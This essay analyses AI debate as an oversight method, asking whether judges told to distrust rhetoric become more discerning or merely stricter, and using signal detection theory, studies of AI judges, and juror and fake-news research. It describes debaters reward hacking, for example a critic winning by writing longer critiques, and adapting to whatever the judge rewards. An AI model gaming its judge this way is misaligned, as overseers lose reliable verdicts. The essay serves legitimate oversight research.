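# Overcorrection and debater adaptation when judges are trained to distrust rhetoric

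## Debate and the judge who is told to discount rhetoric

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue before a human or AI judge, and training rewards the winner. The method depends on the quality of the judge's verdicts, but judges respond to presentation (the length, tone, confidence and formatting of a case) as well as to claims and evidence. Some developers therefore instruct or train judges to discount persuasive presentation. Such a judge may overcorrect, marking down correct answers because they sound confident or come with a full explanation. The debaters may also learn to imitate whatever the judge now trusts, since their reward depends on its verdicts.

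### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People can demonstrate some tasks for a machine to copy, and they can judge others they could not perform themselves, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Debate continues this exchange until the judge can settle the point still in dispute.

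In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. After training, users can read the answer without the argument.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument rather than a full list of each place's merits, but if both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about all the arguments they could have made. In an idealised mathematical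 version, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class includes every problem whose proposed solutions the judge could check unaided, and most theorists believe it includes many more.

The hope for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer depends on the judge. They worried that people evaluate arguments by what they already believe, and their suggested remedies included giving judges better instructions and teaching people to judge. They also suggested telling the judge to punish misleading conduct, but only once the other debater had exposed it. A judge told to discount confident or polished speech in general would penalize it even when the other debater had exposed nothing misleading.

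Human judges seem to benefit from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known developments in science and technology before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Among AI judges weaker than the debaters, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

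### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score, and is updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In debate, the verdict determines the score. People cannot judge the many thousands of debates that training requires, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict human verdicts and stand in for the human judge most of the time. Other researchers use an AI judge from the start.

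Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. One model played two roles under different prompts. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob, the critic, responded to it. A weaker model, kept fixed throughout, read both texts and voted on whether Alice's final answer was right. The researchers sampled its vote eight times. If *k* of the eight votes went to Alice, her reward was *r* = *k*/8 and Bob's was 1 − *r*, so six votes gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. They then used both rewards to update the model that played the two roles.

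This calculation does not use the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues had answer keys and used them to measure progress, but withheld them from debate training because the method is meant for questions without a key. Alice earns the same eighth of a point for a vote whether she wins it with a sound derivation or an impressive layout. A model is reward hacking when it collects reward by exploiting errors in its grader instead of doing the task better. In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew long and he won on almost every problem.

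Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer harms training more than rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. On that view, a suspicious judge is safer. The argument is weaker under the scoring rule that Kenton and colleagues used, where every vote withheld from Alice goes to Bob, because a judge who rejects a correct solution also rewards the critic for attacking it.

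### Rhetoric in 68 detective debates

The clearest case for distrust comes from an experiment at Brown University. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The two sides took turns giving an account of the case, then an argument, then a rebuttal, for six turns in all. Both drew on the facts of the story and were instructed not to invent any.

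The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal and left the other side's words alone. They used four interventions:

- anchoring, in which the speaker keeps returning to a fact from the opening as the standard for everything that follows;
- verbosity, in which the speaker uses more words and more supporting detail;
- jargon, in which ordinary facts appear in legal or forensic vocabulary;
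- fallacies, in which the speaker leans on a faulty form of reasoning such as a false dilemma.

Each intervention was applied to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, with two versions of each. Each of the four stories had one unaltered debate and sixteen altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 participants, who each read one debate and named the side they believed.

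Participants chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side had the rhetorical help, and 49.7% of the time when its opponent had it. The study's main result is half that difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the help (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift occurred whether or not that side was right. This is a problem for training because a debater could raise its reward through rhetoric without improving its answers.

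Liu and colleagues estimated shifts of 7.1 to 11.1 points for the four interventions individually, but none was statistically significant. In the raw counts, only second speakers gained from rhetorical help. Of the 72 participants who read unaltered debates, 70.8% chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker had rhetorical help. With only 72 people in that group, this may be chance.

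The choice of debates matters more. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away; otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and a random sample of wordy or jargon-filled speeches might have less effect. Training would select rhetoric in a similar way, since it also keeps whatever moves the judge. In the verbosity condition, the longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason with its own facts, so some participants who preferred them may have been responding to that evidence.

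After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked participants whether either side had seemed biased, meaning that its style or reasoning might sway a judge. Of the 297 people who had read an altered debate, 88 correctly named the manipulated side. These 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% were right, compared with 51%). The rhetoric supported the true accusation about as often as the false one, so people who discounted it rejected some true accusations as well as some false ones. Because the question about bias came after the verdict, people who had already rejected a side may also have been readier to call it biased. Participants reported bias almost as often in unaltered debates (49%) as in altered ones (55%).

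### Three ways to make a judge distrustful

The easiest method is to put a warning in the judge's prompt. In the Capital One study *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and warned them about a particular cue, a feature of presentation that a judge may take as a sign of correctness or error. The warning about authority said that fake citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct. It raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 on answers with invented citations from 51.0% to 74.8%, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 78.8% to 90.6%. A warning about length did not help Gemma, which scored 76.4% without it and 75.4% with it.

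In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a broader warning to decide conservatively raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1.0. Even a large rise may occur because the judge demands more before it accepts any answer, not because it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second method, the judge gives a verdict, rereads it with an instruction to look for the influence of a named bias, and then decides again. Yin and colleagues found improvements in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, and this time Gemma's accuracy on the length test rose to 91.6%. However, the second pass helped less than the warning on invented citations, correcting 28 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62. In the typical failure, the judge's critique identified the citation as worthless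 but still justified the verdict on the ground that the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

These scores cannot show whether a judge has become too suspicious. In the tests for authority, confidence and formatting, Yin and colleagues always gave the wrong answer the impressive presentation and made the right answer plain, casual or hesitant. A judge that rejected every confident answer would therefore score 100% on the confidence test. Their warning about confidence is also one-sided. It tells the judge to ignore how certain the author sounds, but it expressly forbids only penalising doubt, not penalising confidence.

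The third method trains the judge on pairs of answers that vary in presentation. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of one better and one worse response. For stylistic cues such as length and assertiveness, they had GPT-4o write additional bad responses that looked plausible, contained a subtle error and displayed the cue prominently. They then rewarded the judge for preferring the original good response. They measured how often a correct judgment flipped when a cue was added to the worse response. For a small Qwen model, the training reduced this rate from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without the additional responses reduced it only to 20.7%.

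In the added material, a long or assertive answer was always wrong. A judge trained on such data can improve its training score either by learning to ignore assertiveness or by learning to treat it as a sign of error. The results of Zhou and colleagues give some reason to suspect the second. Before training, the Qwen judge was right on 71.8% of the original test pairs and 61.4% of the pairs with added cues, as expected if the cues misled it. After training, it was right on 72.1% of the originals and 77.4% of the pairs with cues. A judge that had only learned to ignore the cues should do about equally well on both. These results suggest overcorrection but don't measure it, because the figures pool twelve kinds of cue, including the order of the answers, and the rewriting may have made some bad responses easier to spot.

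### Both failures in one debate

A judge overcorrects for a cue when it discounts the cue past its true evidential value and errs in the opposite direction. Suppose that 60% of correct answers sound confident and 50% of wrong ones do. Confidence is then weak evidence of correctness, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A gullible judge might treat the ratio as 3. Correcting it to 1.2 is accurate, and ignoring confidence altogether, which means using a ratio of 1, loses very little. A judge that treats the ratio as 0.5 has overcorrected, because it counts confidence as evidence against an answer.

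Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a warehouse ledger counts one delivery of timber twice, which it does. Alice says flatly that it does, because lines 41 and 187 have the same delivery note number, date and weight, and that the stock total is therefore twelve pallets too high. Bob says he cannot be certain, but the two lines have different invoice numbers and are probably separate deliveries. The judge has been told to beware of confident, elaborate answers, and it sides with Bob. It should have given Alice's tone little weight either way, but it counted her tone against her and discounted the matching delivery note number as well.

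In training, that verdict gives Bob a reward of 1 and Alice 0. If one model plays both roles, as in the DeepMind experiment, each such verdict makes short, hesitant replies a little more likely and detailed assertions a little less likely. Many debates later, the same question comes up. Alice says that the total might be somewhat high and leaves out the line numbers. Bob says that he may well be missing something but sees no duplicate. This is adaptation, in which training changes the debaters' behaviour to follow what the judge rewards. Both debaters now sound modest whatever they have worked out, so the judge can no longer learn anything from their modesty, and the debate lacks the evidence that could have settled the question.

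Debaters can adapt even to a judge that does not overcorrect. A judge might give hesitation the weight it deserves among today's debaters, but that weight would become wrong once hesitating helped debaters win. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against a judge that had learned to distrust rhetoric. The evidence for adaptation comes from training against ordinary judges, as when the critic in Kenton and colleagues' work learned to win by length.

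## A stricter judge and a more discerning judge

When a warning leads a judge to reject more wrong answers, signal detection theory can show whether the judge has become more discerning or merely stricter. Psychologists first used it to study how people notice faint sounds and lights, and later applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and juries.

### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose the judge forms an impression of how correct each answer is, on a single scale, and accepts the answer if the impression exceeds a threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example that fits a judge well. If the impressions of wrong answers average 0 and those of right answers average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 accepts 93%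 of right answers and 31% of wrong ones.

If the threshold rises to 1.5, the judge rejects 93% of wrong answers, up from 69%, but also 31% of right answers, up from 7%. The two groups of impressions have not moved, and if right and wrong answers are equally common, the judge makes as many mistakes as before.

The theory works backwards from rates like these to the position of the threshold and the distance between the groups. It needs the correct rejection rate (CRR), which is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, and the false rejection rate (IRR, for "incorrect rejection rate"), which is the share of right answers it rejects. A function called z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale: a rise from 50%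 to 60% is a step of 0.25, while a rise from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.10. The two measures are then

- discrimination: d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)
- threshold: c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means it leans towards rejecting them. In the example, d′ is 2 at both thresholds, while c rises from −0.5 to +0.5.

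These formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful, and that when it fails, d′ can change just because the threshold moved. Accept-or-reject verdicts alone cannot show whether the assumption holds, so a small change in d′ is weak evidence.

The distinction matters in practice. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This seemed mysterious until researchers found that the radiologists were partly using different thresholds. More training in reading X-rays would have been the wrong remedy for that part of the problem. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images leniently and then re-examine the suspicious ones strictly.

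### Fourteen judges and a plausible explanation

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 14 AI models judging answers to questions about images. The main set had 180 questions about medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 96 of them wrongly and 84 correctly. Each judge saw the image, the question and GPT-5.4 mini's answer, but no answer key, and chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted the two lowest labels as rejections.

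They kept the answer fixed and varied the explanation. Some judges' prompts contained no explanation. Others contained either a plain justification written after the answer, the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with its answer, or a rewritten version using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement.

Without an explanation, the judges rejected on average 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. Plain justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, the original reasoning by 13.8 and deliberate persuasion by 12.5. The rejection rate for right answers also fell, by 10.7 to 11.6 points. The average c dropped by 0.39 to 0.45, while the average d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, with confidence intervals that included zero. The explanations therefore made the judges more lenient but had no clear effect on their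 ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the additional right answers the judges accepted offset most of the additional wrong ones.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient. Gemini responded little to what the explanations contained. Luna's d′ rose by 0.22 to 0.50, although it accepted more wrong answers in a separate test on everyday scenes.

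Persuasive language did not visibly contribute to the effect. Three AI raters scored the explanations for rhetoric on a scale from 1 to 5. Plain justifications averaged 1.52 and the persuasion techniques averaged between about 1.8 and 3.0, but judges did not reject wrong answers any less often when the technique was more rhetorical (the correlation was 0.00). Threats lowered rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and a technique that packed in information lowered it by 14.4. A judge that learned to discount only threats and flattery could still be persuaded by an ordinary paragraph of reasons.

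Some of the control conditions made judges much stricter. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation that belonged to a different question, the judges rejected 74.5% of wrong answers, 32 points more than with no explanation. They also rejected 54.0% of right answers, and d′ again showed no clear change. When the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, GPT-5.4 mini's rejection of wrong answers rose from 17.7% to 58.3%, which would look like progress on a test made up only of wrong answers. But its rejection of right answers rose from 7.1% to 57.1%, so it could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

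These judges may have been easier to sway because the researchers set the commercial models to their lowest level of reasoning and, unlike in a debate, no opponent pointed out flaws in the explanation. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On 70 easy questions, which they answered with 93% accuracy on their own, persuasion lowered their rejection rate for deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

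### What one sentence of warning changes

Cai and colleagues then tested five remedies, each a single sentence added to the prompt, on ten of the judges. The table gives the averages across these judges for persuasive explanations written with access to the image.

| Added sentence | Wrong answers rejected (CRR) | Right answers rejected (IRR) |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
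| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| "Be conservative in accepting the candidate answer as correct." | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| "Determine your own answer before verifying the candidate." | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| "The explanation may bias you." | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| "The explanation may be persuasive." | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| "Summarize the explanation before evaluating the candidate." | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The warning about persuasion, the closest of the five to telling a judge to distrust rhetoric, changed almost nothing on average. Rejection of wrong answers rose for four judges and fell for six. The instruction to be conservative had the largest effect, but about three quarters of it came from two small Gemma models. The other eight judges gained 2 points on average.

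Among judges who saw the same persuasive explanations, the conservative instruction lowered the acceptance of right answers from 88.7% to 85.7%. The paper describes the instruction as raising acceptance of right answers by 11%, but that comparison is with judges who saw no explanation, so it includes the leniency that the explanations produced.

The effect of the sentences is clearer in the results for individual judges. The next table gives the rates reported by Cai and colleagues, along with values of d′ and c newly calculated from those rates.

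| Judge | Added sentence | CRR | IRR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | none | 25.8% | 9.8% | 0.64 | −0.97 |
| Gemma 3-12B | be conservative | 48.5% | 24.8% | 0.64 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 15.7% | 3.8% | 0.77 | −1.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | may be persuasive | 25.3% | 10.9% | 0.57 | −0.95 |
| Gemma 3-4B | none | 36.6% | 30.7% | 0.16 | −0.42 |
| Gemma 3-4B | be conservative | 58.2% | 45.4% | 0.32 | 0.05 |

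For Gemma 3-12B before the instruction, z(25.8%) is −0.65 and z(9.8%) is −1.29, so d′ (their difference) is 0.64 and c (their average) is −0.97. With the instruction, the two z values become −0.04 and −0.68, so d′ is still 0.64 but c rises to −0.36. The judge catches nearly twice as many wrong answers but is no more discerning. By the same calculation, its c without any explanation was −0.32, so the instruction did little more than return the threshold to where it was before the persuasion.

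The persuasion warning made Qwen3-VL-8B stricter and, on these figures, less discerning. With the warning, it rejected 25.3% of wrong answers and 10.9% of right ones. If the warning had moved only its threshold, it would have rejected about 7.6% of right answers while rejecting the same share of wrong ones. Gemma 3-4B became stricter and somewhat more discerning, but its d′ rose only to 0.32, which is still very low.

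The changes in d′, 0.16 and 0.20, could both be due to chance. With 96 wrong and 84 right answers, the standard error of one judge's d′ is roughly 0.2 to 0.3 if each answer counts as a single observation. Comparing the same answers under two prompts reduces the error somewhat, but not enough to rule out chance. Each judge's d′ changed in the same direction as before when the explanations were GPT-5.4 mini's original reasoning, but this is only mild support because the questions and answers were the same. The changes in threshold are much larger.

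The remedies can also rank differently depending on the measure. For Gemini 3 Flash, asking for a summary raised the rejection of wrong answers from 30.8% to 41.7%, while asking the judge to work out its own answer first raised it to 37.4%. But the summary also doubled the rejection of right answers, from 5.2% to 10.8%, while working out an answer left it almost unchanged at 5.4%. Calculated from these rates, d′ fell from 1.12 to 1.03 with the summary and rose to 1.29 with the judge's own answer.

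Other work on language models also suggests that prompts and training often move the threshold more readily than they improve discrimination. *Represented but misread* (2026) used prompts meant to bias models towards one answer when they judged whether texts were AI-written. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models were not already giving nearly the same answer every time, but d′ moved reliably in only 3 of them. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, mainly shifts the threshold too. Instructions about reasonable doubt have a similar effect on juries.

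Better evidence can make a judge more discerning. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for errors in answers meant to be based on a source text. Without the source, it found 61% of the marked errors and raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. With the wrong source, it found 76% of the errors, but false alarms rose to 20.9. With the true source, it found 92%, and false alarms fell to 7.5. The wrong source made the judge stricter, and some of its additional flags happened to be correct.

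### When strictness is worth its cost

A stricter judge can still be a better one. Gemma 3-12B was so lenient under persuasion that the conservative instruction would be worth using in many settings. Among 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, the published rates imply that the instructed judge would catch about 114 more wrong answers and reject 75 more right ones, which is a net gain if the two errors are equally bad. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would catch about 23 more wrong answers and reject 135 more right ones. The instruction would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were at least about six times as bad as rejecting a right one.

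Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable case in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their AI judges reviewed restaurant recommendations and could see the relevant customer reviews. Unlike the image judges, they became stricter when a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the assistant had checked it. Per 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the added detail led the judges to miss 7 fewer errors but reject 105 more correct recommendations. A missed error would have to be fifteen times as harmful as a false rejection to offset the extra rejections. The judges were already catching nearly every error, so becoming stricter could prevent few additional misses.

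The best threshold also depends on how discerning the judge is. Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common and that accepting a wrong one is R times as bad as rejecting a right one. The judge should then accept an answer only if its impression is at least R times as likely to come from a right answer as from a wrong one. Assuming bell curves of equal spread, the best threshold is c = ln(R)/d′. With R = 3, a judge with a d′ of 2 should accept about 67% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones. A judge with Gemma 3-12B's d′ of 0.64 should accept only 8% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. A weak judge that guards against the worse error therefore rejects almost everything and rewards very little correct work.

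Developers have a reason to tighten the judges they use in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model scored 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". At its normal threshold, one AI judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. A Llama model trained with that judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for the same model trained with an answer key.

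Raising the threshold created a different problem. When Yue and Vance made each judge accept only the 35% of answers it rated highest, the judges accepted 13% to 45% of right answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 54% to 92% of those about present-day states. After training with these judges, Llama refused to name 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers instead trained it with an answer key plus random rejections, with the rejection rate set so that the model said "I don't know" equally often overall, it refused 50%. A Qwen model refused 53% to 82% after training with the judges and 19% after training with the answer key and random rejections.

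A single threshold can therefore reject far more answers of some kinds than of others. One judge gave Rome a 0.96 probability of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but its stricter setting required more than 0.98, so it rejected that answer. A small doubt about a whole category was harmless at a lenient threshold but led the judge to reject nearly every answer in that category at the stricter one. The categories in this experiment were subject areas, but a small prejudice against a style of answer could have the same growing effect as the threshold rises.

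### Choosing between two answers

All of these verdicts are absolute, meaning the judge considers one answer and accepts or rejects it. In the simplest form of debate, the verdict is pairwise. The judge must choose between two answers, so a threshold has no role. Call the judge's impressions of the two answers x and y. It picks the first if x is greater than y. If a warning makes the judge more sceptical of everything and lowers both impressions by the same amount, t, the judge compares x − t with y − t and makes the same choice as before.

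A penalty on one style, such as confidence, cancels only if both answers show that style equally. If the judge subtracts p from its impression of any confident answer, and only the first answer is confident, it compares x − p with y.

The effect can be large. In the signal detection model, a judge with a d′ of 1 picks the right answer from a pair 76% of the time. If the judge subtracts one standard deviation from its score for each confident answer, its accuracy falls to 50% when only the right answer is confident and rises to 92% when only the wrong answer is confident. If the two cases are equally common, its average accuracy is 71%, which is lower than without the penalty. A test in which the confident answer is always the wrong one, like the confidence test that Yin and colleagues used, would include only the cases where the judge's accuracy is 92%.

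In a two-answer debate, a warning that only makes the judge more cautious about everything should not change who wins. If a warning changes the results, it has altered the judge's discrimination or penalised something that one side does more than the other. A preference for whoever speaks first would also still affect the results, because it favours one side. The leniency that Cai and colleagues measured should matter less when both debaters give plausible explanations, because both answers benefit, than when only one does.

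The DeepMind debates on mathematics problems lacked this protection because the judge voted on a single solution. A judge that became stricter about all solutions would have shifted reward to the critic in every debate, even when the solution was right.

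## What warnings do to human judges

Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to warnings about a possible bias. Wilson and Brekke reviewed the early experiments in 1994 and found "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects" (quoted in *Overcoming Bias*). Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's flexible correction model explains how similar warnings can remove a bias, reverse it or create a new one.

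### Correcting for an imagined bias

According to the model, people correct a judgment only if they look for a source of bias, find one, have a theory of its direction and size, and are willing and able to adjust for it. They adjust according to their theory, which may be wrong.

Suppose a confident delivery raises a judge's impression of a case by *b*, and the judge believes the effect was *e*. The judge subtracts *e*, which leaves a bias of *b* − *e*. If *b* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.8, the judge rates the case 0.5 lower than it deserves. If the delivery had no effect, a judge with the same *e* rates the case 0.8 too low. A judge who wrongly believes that the confidence was off-putting will adjust upward and make the original bias larger.

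In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) tested the model on Ohio State University students. In the first experiment, 120 students read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. The speaker had either praised Ohio State students or compared them unfavourably with those at a rival university, and his arguments were either strong or weak. Just before rating the proposal, half the students read a request not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them.

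Without the request, students favoured the proposal more when they liked the speaker (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardised scale). With it, they favoured the proposal slightly more when they disliked him (0.23 against −0.07). Strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones, but the request did not enlarge that difference. The students changed how they treated the speaker without weighing his arguments any better. But the request came after they had read the speech, so it could not have made them read more carefully.

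The second experiment used only strong arguments and varied how much thought the students gave them. The attentive group read that the exams might begin the next year and had only one digit to remember. The distracted group read that the exams were ten years away and had to memorise a seven-digit number. Among unwarned students, the likable speaker had an advantage of 6.1 points in the distracted group and only 0.6 in the attentive group, on a scale from −16 to 16. The warning reduced the likable speaker's advantage by about 5.7 points on average, with no clear difference between the groups. This roughly matched the bias in the distracted group. The attentive students had almost no bias to correct, so after the warning they found the dislikable speaker more persuasive.

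A warning might therefore do the most harm to a debate judge who was already concentrating on the evidence. This result needs a larger test, because the experiment had only 56 students in eight conditions. Petty and colleagues had also left out the students who took part after Ohio State lost a football match to the same rival. The warning did not make those students try harder to ignore the speaker, and it did not change their ratings. People may choose not to correct for a dislike they think is justified.

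### Jurors and eyewitnesses

Courts have long relied on warnings of this kind, and Wegener, Kerr and colleagues (2000) applied the model to them in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments*. In 2012 New Jersey introduced a detailed instruction for judges to read to juries in eyewitness cases. It explains how memory fails, lists conditions that make an identification less reliable, and states that a witness's confidence alone may not indicate accuracy. Psychologists and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, praised it.

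Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the New Jersey instruction on 335 people recruited online. Each watched a video, about 35 minutes long, of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with strong identification evidence, the police officer running the photo line-up did not know who the suspect was, told the witness that the culprit might not be in it, and showed eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no such warning, showed five photographs and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards. The video ended with either the New Jersey instruction or a shorter one based on Florida's, which does not discuss the weaknesses of memory.

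The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by more than half, but the drop was the same 14 percentage points for weak and strong identifications. The table shows these results beside those of two other experiments that Papailiou and colleagues describe.

| Experiment | What jurors received | Convictions, weak identification | Convictions, strong identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues | Florida-style instruction | 23% | 26% |
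| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% |
| Greene | no eyewitness instruction | 3% | 41% |
| Greene | *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 7% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | 24 teaching slides | 16% | 55% |

If a conviction counts as accepting the identification, the conviction rates in the New Jersey experiment imply that jurors' threshold for accepting it, c, rose from 0.69 to 1.26. Their ability to tell strong identifications from weak ones, d′, stayed close to zero, going from 0.10 to 0.17. The standard error of that change is about 0.34, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. The results are better evidence that jurors became more sceptical than that they learned nothing. *Henderson Instructions*, a separate test with 468 adults, also found general scepticism instead of greater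 sensitivity to quality.

American courts adopted the *Telfaire* instruction, an older and shorter warning, in the 1970s. In Greene's experiment, it eliminated most convictions based on strong identifications. Jurors were already acquitting almost everyone when the identification was weak, so more suspicion could only reduce convictions when it was strong. The AI judges of restaurant recommendations were in a similar position.

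The slides tested by Pawlenko, Safer, Wise and Holfeld had the effect New Jersey wanted. Their 293 students convicted less often on weak identifications and more often on strong ones. Papailiou and colleagues suggest the source of the lesson may have mattered. The students saw the slides before the trial materials, apparently as information from the researchers. Jurors who hear a judge spend fifteen minutes on the failings of eyewitnesses may reasonably infer that the judge distrusts the eyewitness in their case. If so, the same slides might also produce general suspicion if a judge showed them, but Papailiou and colleagues did not test this. Their results would also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the New Jersey instruction took three times as long to read as the other one.

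Expert witnesses who explain the weaknesses of eyewitness memory also tend to make jurors more sceptical. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports Leippe and Eisenstadt's summary of 12 studies from before 1995. Expert testimony increased scepticism in 10 of them but improved sensitivity in only 2 of the 8 that allowed a test. Papailiou and colleagues discuss an exception. In work by Cutler and colleagues, an expert called by one side made jurors more sensitive, while a court-appointed expert only made them more sceptical. Cutler and colleagues proposed that people examine a claim more closely when its source has an interest in the outcome.

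General scepticism may still be an improvement in a criminal court. Alan Zegas, a defence lawyer in one of the cases behind the New Jersey instruction, welcomed the result, arguing that convicting an innocent person is far worse than freeing a guilty one (WGBH, *A Judge's Guidance Makes Jurors Suspicious of Any Eyewitness*, 2016). Yokum called it an open question. The argument does not apply to a debate between two answers, where the judge has no equivalent of acquittal.

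### Games that teach people to spot fake news

In *Bad News*, a free browser game, players run an invented fake-news business and learn six manipulation techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and attacks on opponents. The developers hoped that practising these techniques would help players recognise them later. In early studies, people rated headlines before and after playing. They trusted false headlines less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that they had become better at spotting misinformation.

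Several of those studies gave little attention to true headlines. One used 18 false items and 3 true ones and left the true ones out of its published analysis. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*, with 17,867 participants in all. It measured discrimination as the chance that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one. Unlike d′, this measure doesn't assume that ratings of true and false headlines are equally spread.

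Players improved at telling true headlines from false ones by only 0.08 standard deviations compared with people who played *Tetris* or did nothing, which was not statistically significant. Their tendency to call headlines false, whether they were or not, rose by 0.41. The largest study found a small improvement in discrimination, but its true headlines were famous facts, such as Donald Trump's wish to build a wall on the Mexican border. Players rated these at 6.1 out of 7 before the game, so general suspicion was unlikely to change their minds about them.

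Modirrousta-Galian and Higham offer several explanations. Players may have demanded more evidence before trusting anything. They may also have learned to recognise the techniques correctly and then found them in true news, since reputable newspapers also write emotional headlines. Both changes would produce the same ratings, so the data cannot show which occurred. A third possibility is that people noticed that most of the tests contained many more false headlines than true ones. This could not explain the result for *Go Viral!*, whose test was balanced.

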